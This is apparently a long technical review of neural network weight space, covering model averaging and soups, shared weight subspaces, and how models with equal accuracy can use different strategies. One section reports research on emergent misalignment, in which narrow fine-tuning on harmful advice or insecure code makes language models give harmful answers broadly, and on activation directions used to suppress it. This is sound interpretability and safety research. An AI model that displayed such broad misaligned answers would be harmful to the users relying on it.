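Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa-base, the original and another team's reimplementation, on the same datasets. The resulting models grouped in weight space by base model, whatever their fine-tuning data. Pretraining moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, so two models from different bases stay far apart even if they learn the same task. They conclude that models with a given ability can be found in many regions of weight space, and that fine-tuning reaches one near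 its starting point.

### The generalised loss

Clustering shows where models lie in weight space, but not how well the models between them perform. Comparing models for different tasks is difficult because each classification head works for only one task. An MNLI head's labels don't apply to a film review, for example, and Qin and colleagues' MNLI and SST-2 models scored near chance on each other's task.

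Gueta and colleagues got round this with what they call the generalised loss. To calculate it for a model and a target dataset, they

1. remove the model's head and keep the encoder, meaning all the layers below the head;
2. freeze the encoder's weights, ω;
3. train a new head, φ, on the target dataset's training examples;
4. measure the loss of the encoder and its new head on the target dataset's test examples.

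In symbols,

φ*(ω) = argmin over φ of L_train(φ, ω), and L_g(ω) = L_test(φ*(ω), ω).

The third step is linear probing, so its loss is convex and repeated runs give nearly the same result. The generalised loss is low if a linear head can perform the target task well using the encoder's features, even if the encoder was tuned for something else. It can therefore be used to compare an MNLI model, an SST-2 model and every mixture of them on any classification dataset.

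### Models from inside the region

The generalised loss was often lowest in the middle of the line between two models, even when one was fine-tuned on MNLI and the other on SST-2. Gueta and colleagues then drew random mixtures of all the models in a group, using positive coefficients that add up to one. They compared these mixtures with the group's own fine-tuned models and with models from outside the group. The percentages below give the share of comparisons in which the first kind of model had a loss at least as low as the second's.

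| Group | Outside models | Fine-tuned vs outside | Mixtures vs outside | Mixtures vs fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI models | Models for other datasets | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| NLI models | Models for other tasks | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Models for 12 varied datasets | Base model, shifted at random | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

They tested each group on the datasets it had trained on, except that they left the adversarial ANLI out of the NLI tests.

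The first row is the most informative comparison between mixtures and fine-tuned models, because all of them come from training on the same dataset and were scored on the same test. The sample is small, though, with five fine-tuned models and five mixtures, so 88% is 22 of 25 comparisons. In the other two rows, the mixtures had an advantage because the score was an average over several datasets, and a mixture combines models trained on each of those datasets, while a fine-tuned model was trained on only one.

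Random mixtures also test the middle of a region much better than its edges. If the mixing weights for 30 models are drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one, the largest weight is only about 0.13 on average, so nearly every mixture is close to the plain average. The test could easily miss an area of poor performance near the edge. The shifted base models in the last row are also a weak comparison, since there is no reason for a random change to help with any task.

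### What a new head can hide

Retraining the head can make a barrier disappear, as the two networks with exchanged neurons show. Their mixtures compute (1 − 2α)²·x instead of x. At α = 0.25, the first-layer weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Retraining only the output weights changes them to 2 and −2, and the network then computes f(x) = x exactly. This works at every point on the line except the midpoint, where the first-layer weights are zero. The high barrier that the ordinary loss gives between these networks therefore shrinks to a single point under the generalised loss.

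In a deep network, the head can repair only the last step, so it cannot recover information that the lower layers have lost. Low generalised loss therefore rules out severe damage from mixing, but not milder damage. Gueta and colleagues found a region in which encoders have useful features. Qin and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect because they scored the mixtures of T5 models without retraining anything.

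However, a new head does not erase all differences between models. Every MNLI model beat every outside model on MNLI, even though all the models got a new head trained on the same data. The MNLI models had better features for that task, and mixing preserved the improvement.

### The edges of the region

Gueta and colleagues also extended the lines past the fine-tuned models. The point at α = 2, for example, is as far beyond model B as B is from A. The loss rose rapidly in both directions at all three levels of similarity. They describe the region as having a fairly flat base and steep cliffs, with fine-tuned models near the edge. This would explain why mixtures often did better than the models they came from.

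They then started from the average of the MNLI models and moved in random directions. Models up to about as far from the average as the fine-tuned ones performed just as well, but models farther out performed much worse. Most changes of that size are therefore harmless, so the directions in which MNLI models differ from one another are not special. The models share the move from the base model to the centre of the region, while the differences between seeds look more like noise that has little effect on performance. The absence of a barrier between two MNLI models is thus less informative about their strategies, since a random change of the same size would not have produced a barrier either.

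The one exception was the direction from the centre towards the origin, where all weights are zero. Moving that way did no harm, even well beyond the distance of the fine-tuned models. Gueta and colleagues had no explanation for this, but it may be because RoBERTa rescales its activations after each layer, which cancels much of the effect of shrinking all the weights together.

Their account, in which each dataset has a single region around a given base model, also conflicts with Juneja and colleagues' finding of several basins for one dataset.

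### Averages as starting points

If the centre of the region contains something useful for many tasks, it should be a better place to start fine-tuning than the base model. Gueta and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, starting each time from an average of models for the other datasets only. They used BitFit, which trains only a small subset of the weights. They report an average gain of 3.06 points of accuracy in the abstract and 4.04 in the body of the paper. The 12 separate gains average 4.03, so the figure in the body is correct.

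Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on RTE, 9.9 on MNLI and 8.9 on QNLI, but by less than half a point on BoolQ, CoLA and WiC, and it fell by 1.4 on WNLI. RTE, MNLI and QNLI are all inference datasets, and the average for each still included models trained on the other two, so much of the benefit may have come from related tasks. However, the MNLI result shows that the centre holds something the base model lacks, since BitFit reached 63.0% starting from the centre and only 53.2% starting from the base.

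Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) had earlier done a similar experiment with a small version of T5 in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining*. They averaged all the available models from one family of datasets, again leaving out the target, and then fine-tuned the average in full. The table gives the mean accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Starting point | General tasks | NLI | Twitter |
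|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8 | 67.7 | 55.7 |
| Average of general models | 68.1 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| Average of NLI models | 69.0 | 70.7 | 54.5 |
| Average of Twitter models | 64.2 | 66.7 | 52.9 |

For Twitter tasks, every averaged model was a worse starting point than the base model, and the average of Twitter models was the worst. This fits with Gueta and colleagues finding no Twitter cluster, although they used a different base model. Starting from one fine-tuned model, chosen for its large training set, usually worked better than starting from an average.

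These results are even weaker evidence about weight space than those with a retrained head, for the same reason. Choshen and colleagues point out that further training may repair errors that averaging introduced. The averaged model could therefore be a good starting point for training without performing well itself.

### Averaging and robustness in image models

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested averaged models without further training, on data from new sources. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It can classify an image without fine-tuning by picking the best-fitting caption, such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but worse on drawings, unusual photographs and other images unlike ImageNet's. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of CLIP's weights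 before and after fine-tuning. The results below, in per cent, are for the halfway point between the two.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway average | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both endpoint models on ImageNet and on the shifted images. Under shift, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods and 8.3 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. On all six test sets, accuracy at every point on the line between the two models was at least the weighted average of the endpoints' accuracies. This meets the stricter standard for a connection between models of unequal accuracy.

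Yet fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. A model that had lost much of its robustness was therefore still linearly connected to one that had kept it, so a failure to generalise is not a sign that a model has left the region. The connection also held between the base model and its fine-tuned version, as one would expect if what matters is staying close to the base.

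In the follow-up paper *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, varying settings such as the learning rate and length of training, and averaged the resulting models. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the models. A greedy soup starts with the best model, goes through the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if adding it does not lower the average's accuracy on held-out ImageNet images.

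| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second best | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Averaged outputs (ensemble) | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |

Averaging helped more on shifted images than on ImageNet. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points better on the shifted sets. The two best single models were half a point apart on ImageNet and four points apart on shifted images, so robustness depends largely on chance when a model is chosen by ImageNet accuracy, and less on chance when models are averaged.

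A greedy soup cannot show that all fine-tuned models share a basin, because it leaves out any model that would make the average perform worse. It kept only five of the 72 models. The uniform soup is better evidence, since it includes every model and still performs nearly as well as the best one. However, Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some models, mainly those fine-tuned with high learning rates.

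### Why averaging needs different mistakes

A small extension of the toy sentiment classifier shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that it has a third input, for whether the reviewer recommends the film, and that each of three models relies on one input alone, with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On ordinary reviews the three cues agree, and every model is perfect. On a new website each cue misleads 20% of the time, independently of the others, so every model scores 80%. The average of the three has weights of one third each and follows the majority of the cues. Its accuracy is

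0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

Three models that all relied on adjectives would have gained nothing, because their average would be the same model again.

This classifier is linear, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. In a deep network the two can differ. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup of two models and an ensemble of the same two:

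L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½α(1−α)·[−L″_soup(α) + β²·E(Var(Δf))].

L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line, β adjusts the soup's confidence, and Δf is the difference between the two models' outputs. The variance is over the possible labels, weighted by the soup's probabilities, and E averages it over the test examples. The curvature term favours the soup if the loss is convex along the line. The variance term always favours the ensemble, and it grows as the models' outputs diverge on examples where the soup is unsure. Differences between the models therefore make an ensemble useful, but also make it harder for a soup to match it.

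Wortsman and colleagues measured the gain from averaging two models' weights as the accuracy of the averaged model minus the mean accuracy of the original two. The gain tended to be larger when the angle between the two task vectors was closer to 90 degrees. Low learning rates produced models so alike that averaging their weights worked about as well as ensembling them, but neither method was at its best. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates, the ensemble beat the averaged model because the models had moved too far apart to average well.

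Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Model Ratatouille*, state that the models must be accurate, diverse and averageable. To try to make them more diverse but still averageable, they fine-tuned copies of one base model on different auxiliary tasks, fine-tuned each copy again on the target task, and averaged the results. Unlike the models in an ordinary soup, the copies began the last stage from different weights.

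They tested on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several styles or sources, such as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. They trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out. Their averages beat the equivalent soups by half a point overall. Pairs of models with different auxiliary tasks made errors on different images more often than other pairs did, and the more a pair's errors differed, the more averaging improved accuracy on the unseen source. The best pair combined a model fine-tuned directly from the base with one first trained on an auxiliary task.

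However, the connection broke for two target tasks when the auxiliary task was classifying medical images from the RxRx dataset. One target task used photographs of wild animals, and the other used a different kind of medical image. The connection held for a target task with everyday objects. Ramé and colleagues suggest that either the auxiliary or the target task must resemble the pretraining task. Pretraining therefore seems to limit how different two models can become before averaging them stops working.

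*Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) combines vision models fine-tuned on different distribution shifts rather than on a single training set. It finds that the merged models do better on new domains than ensembles do.

An OOD gain from averaging is thus evidence that the models share a region of weight space but behave differently. If they gave the same answers to every new example, averaging would have nothing to correct. The same high score can come from models that rely on different cues, as in the toy example, so the success of averaging does not show that the models share a strategy.

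### Evidence from language models

The gains for text have been smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5 on four GLUE tasks, 32 times each. The greedy soup raised accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 93.0% for BERT and from 94.6% to 94.7% for T5, but it did not improve BERT on two of the tasks. They tested these soups only on data from the same source as the training data, where averaging had helped vision models least.

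*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) covers much newer models. It uses four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 12 publicly available versions of each, fine-tuned for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. Hitit and colleagues merged between two and 12 of these versions at a time and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks.

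Only task arithmetic, which adds the task vectors to the base model, reliably beat both the base and the best single version. The improvement was generally below 1%. Two more elaborate methods, TIES-Merging and Model Stock, stayed close to the base model's score. For Model Stock this is partly by design. It moves from the base model towards the average of the N fine-tuned models by a fraction

t = N·cos θ / [1 + (N − 1)·cos θ],

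where θ is the typical angle between their task vectors. With 12 models and a cosine of 0.02, t is about 0.2, so the method keeps only a fifth of the average change. The merged weights stayed very close to the base model, which suggests that the task vectors were nearly at right angles, or small to begin with.

These benchmarks cover subjects such as science and common sense, and Hitit and colleagues did not divide them into in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests relative to the fine-tuning data. The study is therefore only weak evidence about robustness. It does show that adding a dozen unrelated changes to a modern language model need not ruin it, which fits the idea of a region around the base model. The small gains suggest that the fine-tuned models had little complementary knowledge, or that adding task vectors is a poor way to extract it.

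Zhang and colleagues directly measured loss on text from other sources along paths between small GPT-2 models trained with two different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW is the standard choice, and Muon is a newer one that spreads its changes more evenly over the directions in each weight matrix. The models did not share a base, so the researchers first rearranged one to match the other, then trained a path with one bend between them. On the training source, loss along the path rose only slightly above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. On other sources, it fell below that average for nearly every dataset they tried. For instance, when the two ends were trained on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia, models along the path had a lower loss than the weighted average on a collection of stories.

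A mixture can have a lower loss than the weighted average and still be worse than the better of the two models. Zhang and colleagues also trained the bend in the path for up to ten passes over the original data, so part of the advantage of the models in the middle may come from this extra training rather than from combining two different solutions.

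## Shared subspaces and shared activation directions

Two fine-tuned models can average well even if their weights moved in unrelated directions, so successful averaging doesn't show that they changed in the same way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) claims that networks of one design end up using the same small set of directions in weight space, whatever their task. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, mainly because most of the models started from a common base. Activations give a better test. Language models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and a direction found in the activations of one model can be used to suppress this behaviour in others. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehave broadly, but the direction found in them is different.

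### Extracting a common subspace

Kaushik and colleagues work on one layer at a time. Take a layer whose weights form a table of 768 rows and 768 columns, a typical size for a vision transformer (a Transformer that classifies images). Five hundred such models give 384,000 columns, each a list of 768 numbers. The method then

1. subtracts a mean, μ, from the weights;
2. finds the direction along which the columns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on (a singular value decomposition);
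3. keeps the first k directions as the columns of a matrix U;
4. rebuilds each model's table W as Ŵ = μ + UUᵀ(W − μ).

The last step discards the part of W − μ that lies outside the k directions. The first k directions capture a share (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the variance, where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values.

This restriction still leaves each model many coefficients of its own. With k = 16, it has 16 × 768 = 12,288 for that layer, instead of 589,824 weights.

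The collection included about 500 vision transformers, 50 LLaMA3-8B models, 177 GPT-2 models and eight versions of Flan-T5, mostly from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also included 500 LoRA adapters (sets of added weights) for Mistral-7B. Kaushik and colleagues did not filter the models, and the collections are less varied than one would expect from their size. More than half of the listed GPT-2 models belong to one user's series, named after software projects such as Moodle. Some of the vision transformers seem, from their names, to differ only in a training setting such as the learning-rate schedule.

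### Projecting unseen models

Kaushik and colleagues tested the 16-dimensional subspace on vision transformers used to define it and on five others. They call these five OOD, which here means that they were left out of the decomposition.

| Vision transformers | Original accuracy | Accuracy after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to find the subspace | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.3 |
| Not used | 91.3% | 87.8% | 3.5 |

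Projection lowers the score for unseen models by 3.5 points. The 6.3-point difference between 94.1 and 87.8 doesn't measure this drop, because both are scores after projection, for different groups of models.

The Mistral-7B experiment held out nine tasks and built the subspace from adapters for other tasks. Answers were scored with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. The original adapters scored 73.7. Projecting them onto a subspace built from 50 other adapters cut the score to 55.8. With more adapters the score was higher, at 66.1 for 150, 71.9 for 250 and 72.3 for 450. Fifty tasks were evidently too few to supply the directions needed for a new task.

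The only results reported for LLaMA, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 are plots of how the variance is spread over the directions. These plots cannot show whether a projected model still does its task.

### What the base contributes

Models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their weights because they started with the same weights. Suppose the base has length 100 and 500 models each add a task vector of length 1, with all the task vectors at right angles to one another and to the base. The models have learned nothing in common, but the direction of the base still accounts for 10,000 / 10,001, or 99.99%, of the models' total squared length. After subtracting the base from each model, no direction accounts for more than 0.2%.

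Real models behave somewhat like this. *CERSA* (2026) compared a large vision transformer before and after full fine-tuning on eight image datasets and found that the leading directions of its attention weights hardly changed.

Kaushik and colleagues subtract a mean, μ, rather than the base weights, and how much of the base this removes depends on the version of the method. In the simplest version, μ contains one average for each of the 768 positions in a column, taken over all columns of all models, so nearly all of the base remains. If the method compresses rows as well as columns, the algorithm as written subtracts the average model, which removes most of the base, but the last step puts it back. They use both versions, and they list their feature-wise centring as one way the method departs from their theory, in which centring would cancel the base weights.

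The base complicates the accuracy test whether or not it is included in μ. If it isn't, the leading directions largely describe the base. If it is, every rebuilt model starts from a good average model and keeps its own first and last layers, which the decomposition leaves out. The useful comparison would be with μ alone, using the same last layer. If that scored nearly 87.8%, the 16 directions would have added little.

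Kaushik and colleagues compared their subspace with the directions left out of it, not with a random subspace of the same size. Models rebuilt from the left-out directions did far worse, but this is an easy test to pass because those are by construction the directions along which the weights vary least. One of their variance plots includes a reference curve for models with independent directions, but models can beat that curve just by sharing a base model.

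This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Mistral adapters. LoRA freezes the base weights and learns a separate change, the product BA of two thin matrices, so the adapter files contain no base weights. However, Kaushik and colleagues decomposed A and B separately, and note that many pairs give the same product. Also, A starts from random values, so runs with the same seed would share some of A before training.

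They also built a subspace from adapters for RoBERTa-base and trained only the coefficients on a held-out task. This averaged 84.0 over six GLUE tasks, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. They did not test a random basis, though it would have been easy to add because they took their set-up from VeRA, which trains small vectors around frozen random matrices.

The best evidence against the objection comes from nine image networks trained from random weights. When Kaushik and colleagues left out the target network and kept 80% of the variance, mean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. However, the subspace describes single filters, which in these networks are mostly patches of three by three numbers or fewer. Reordering a network's neurons only reorders its filters, so the subspace stays the same. The result therefore suggests that filters in different image networks are made from similar small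 patterns, but it doesn't show that the filters are arranged in similar ways. There is no equivalent test on language models trained from scratch.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026), from the same group, bases its method on the much safer assumption that adapters of a single pretrained model share a subspace. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a kind of data, cites the universal subspace as a promising but "still preliminary" discovery.

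### Changes with the base removed

Task vectors avoid the problem because they are the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The clusters of task vectors that Gueta and colleagues found show that models fine-tuned on the same task tend to change in similar directions. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same in robot-control models, each adapted from a single demonstration. Updates for the same task aligned strongly even when the surroundings differed. Updates for different tasks in the same surroundings aligned only slightly more than updates that shared neither.

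In image classification, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) split the task vectors for three large datasets into a shared part and parts unique to each dataset. Adding the shared part to the base model raised accuracy on ImageNet, which was not one of the three, by over 0.5%, while adding the unique parts had little effect. The shared part was larger than the unique parts for two digit datasets, but the task vectors for the large datasets had more that was unique to each. How much two solutions share therefore varies with the data, which fits poorly with a single universal subspace.

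A common base is itself a reason for models to move in similar directions. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, give a simple argument for runs on the same task that differ only in their random start. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the base, and treat it as fixed. Every run moves downhill, so every update τ satisfies

g·τ < 0.

All the updates therefore have a positive component along −g, and the average cosine between two runs is above zero. For example, the updates (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) differ in their second coordinate, but both go downhill along the first, and their cosine is 0.6. The argument holds only near the base model, so it doesn't guarantee the same for fully trained models.

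Across different bases the agreement disappears. Kawamoto and colleagues compared LoRA updates for seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining, and updates for one task were nearly at right angles. Their theory predicts this if each model's pretraining fixes its internal coordinates independently and at random. For an adapter with 288 equal blocks, each 64 rows high, the typical cosine should be at most

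1/√(288 × 64) ≈ 0.007.

Giving every model the sum of all seven models' updates produced nearly the same average accuracy as using separate adapters. Models can evidently do one task equally well after updates that have almost no direction in common.

Fine-tuning may change models' behaviour in similar ways even when the directions of their weight changes don't show the similarity. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measures how strongly each of six models matches images with text prompts, and how fine-tuning shifts these matches. The shifts had an average cosine of 0.47 between different models fine-tuned on the same task, compared with 0.23 between different tasks in one model.

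### Emergent misalignment

In language models, the closest parallel to the inference from robustness is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models trained to write insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) produced it in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by fine-tuning one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports advice. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, the copies gave misaligned but coherent answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The three models thus generalised similarly despite being trained on different data.

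Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models from four families and found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two of the models. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often prevented the misalignment.

Like ordinary skills, misalignment learned in fine-tuning generalises better across subjects than across tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that models trained to give bad tutoring stayed misaligned when tutoring in other subjects. Changing the task, for instance from tutoring to critique, sharply reduced the misalignment even when the subject was similar.

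### One direction in several models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked inside such models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The usual way to find a misalignment direction, which Haseeb and Tahir also follow, is to record a layer's activations for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and average the difference:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,misaligned − hᵢ,aligned).

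One can test whether the direction matters by removing it from the activations while the model runs. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes h − (h·v̂)v̂. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Intervening along a direction extracted from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misaligned behaviour in another.

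A high cosine similarity could still come from the base model. If several models are given the same harmful and harmless answers, part of the difference between their activations on the two sets reflects the texts themselves, which the base model probably distinguishes too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how fine-tuning changed the activations. The changes on the narrow training prompts and on unrelated test questions overlapped moderately to highly, so the same internal change seems to occur on both kinds of prompt, at least within one model. In the same paper, varying the learning schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model with an equally low training loss.

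Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the shared direction comes from shared attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each of 368 heads, they copied its output from a fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance.

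They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with the base model's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

This comparison has a random control and a way to isolate what differs from the base model, both of which the universal subspace tests lacked. However, the heads might only pass on changes made in earlier layers.

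Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. The swapped-in outputs restored 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, which is evidence that the models share a strategy as well as a direction. The study is small, with nine test prompts and one seed per model, and all the answers used to find the directions came from the medical model.

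### Where the shared direction fails

Suppressing a behaviour with a transferred direction is weak evidence that models share that direction unless other directions fail to suppress it. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a fitted linear map to transfer directions from one model family to another. Across four families, the mapped directions reduced the unwanted behaviour, measured as "code spillover", by 13 to 46 points. Random directions and directions orthogonal to the mapped ones worked about as well. Disturbing the activations may have been enough to reduce the behaviour, so the result does not show that the families share a misalignment direction.

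Even within one base model, the direction depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3.1 models. Models trained on harmful advice or general chat had similar directions, but the cosine similarity between these and the directions from models trained on code was low, and sometimes negative, at every layer. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code direction from it made it more misaligned.

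Hendrycks and colleagues measured only behaviour on new data, while these experiments also measured an internal feature. Advice models that misbehaved similarly on new questions also had similar directions, but this did not hold between advice and code models, even though they shared a base model and both kinds of training can produce broad misalignment. An observer who saw only the models' answers to unrelated questions could not have told which pairs shared a direction.

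## Equal scores, different strategies

Two models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data can reach nearly the same accuracy and still classify text in different ways. The clearest evidence comes from 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. Their scores on ordinary MNLI examples differed by at most 1.2 points, but their scores on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut ranged from 5% to 55%. Juneja and colleagues found that loss barriers tend to separate the models that rely on the shortcut most from those that rely on it least. It is less clear how common such splits are with other base models.

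### A diagnostic set for word overlap

An NLI model can get many MNLI examples right just by checking whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted 2,380 examples in MNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The correct label is entailment in 2,139 of them (90%), so a model that always answers "entailment" when it sees such overlap is usually right. The other 241 are so few among the 391,722 training examples that they do little to train the model out of this shortcut.

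HANS is a diagnostic set for this shortcut. One example pairs the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Every word matches, so a model that relies on overlap answers "entailment". The right answer is non-entailment, because the lawyer may not have visited the doctor. HANS has only these two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment. It also contains pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that relies fully on word overlap scores 100% on those and 0% on the others, while guessing gives 50% on both.

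HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts. One is to treat any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, which leads to the wrong conclusion that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The other is to treat any complete clause in the premise as entailed, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept".

### One hundred copies of BERT

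In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Each run made three passes over the data.

The 100 models look very similar on new MNLI examples from the training genres. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and they tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. If two models were each right 84% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree on only about 73%. κ, which measures agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, is therefore roughly 0.74.

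On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the five kinds of sentence in this group.

| How the sentences differ | Lowest model | Mean | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| A prepositional phrase follows the subject | 4 | 41 | 76 |
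| The premise has a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The premise joins two nouns with "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The premise is passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Every model failed on the passive pairs. Nearly all of them took "The student was stopped by the doctor" to entail "The student stopped the doctor". For each of the other two shortcuts, no model scored above 24% on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models from the seeds that generalised best therefore relied less on word overlap, but none handled sentence structure reliably.

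These scores show that equal accuracy and high agreement on familiar text do not guarantee a shared strategy. They do not show how often the models would disagree on new ordinary text, because HANS is a constructed test rather than a natural shift. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training had reached different minima, all equally good for MNLI, but they could not test this because they had compared only the models' answers.

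### The convexity gap

Juneja and colleagues took the same 100 models and interpolated between every pair, measuring the loss on 512 MNLI examples at steps of one tenth. They needed a stricter measure than the ordinary loss barrier, which compares mixtures only with the two models at the ends. Suppose that the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are

0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30, 0.50.

No mixture has a higher loss than the ends, so the loss barrier over the whole line is zero. But between the second and fourth points the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and falls again, so the barrier on that part of the line is 0.15.

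The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any part of the line. If BH is the loss barrier between two points, then

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = sup over γ, β of BH(γθ_A + (1−γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1−β)θ_B), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

The values γ and β mark where the sub-segment begins and ends. In the example, the gap is at least 0.15. Any two models in a basin with tolerance ε have a convexity gap of at most ε. As with barriers, a gap that small does not guarantee that two models share such a basin.

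### Clusters of connected models

Juneja and colleagues clustered the models by convexity gap, grouping those with small gaps between them. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, not HANS scores. One cluster contained 88 models and the other 12.

They also looked directly at the lines between models, using the five best and the five worst on the word-overlap pairs. Models within each group were well connected to one another, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples tended to rise along the lines between the groups. Different neuron orderings probably don't explain this rise, because a search for a better matching of the neurons within each attention head left them all in their original order.

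The experiment also covered two other tasks, QQP and CoLA. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words, and the rearrangement may or may not change the meaning. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the OOD sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP and 48 on CoLA. The table gives the mean score of each cluster, multiplied by 100.

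| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | HANS word-overlap pairs (accuracy) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | QQP (F1) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP (F1) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Same sources (correlation) | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA | New sources (correlation) | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The MNLI result is by far the strongest. On QQP, the clusters differ by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set. On CoLA, the "smaller cluster" is a single model, so its better performance on new sources could be a fluke.

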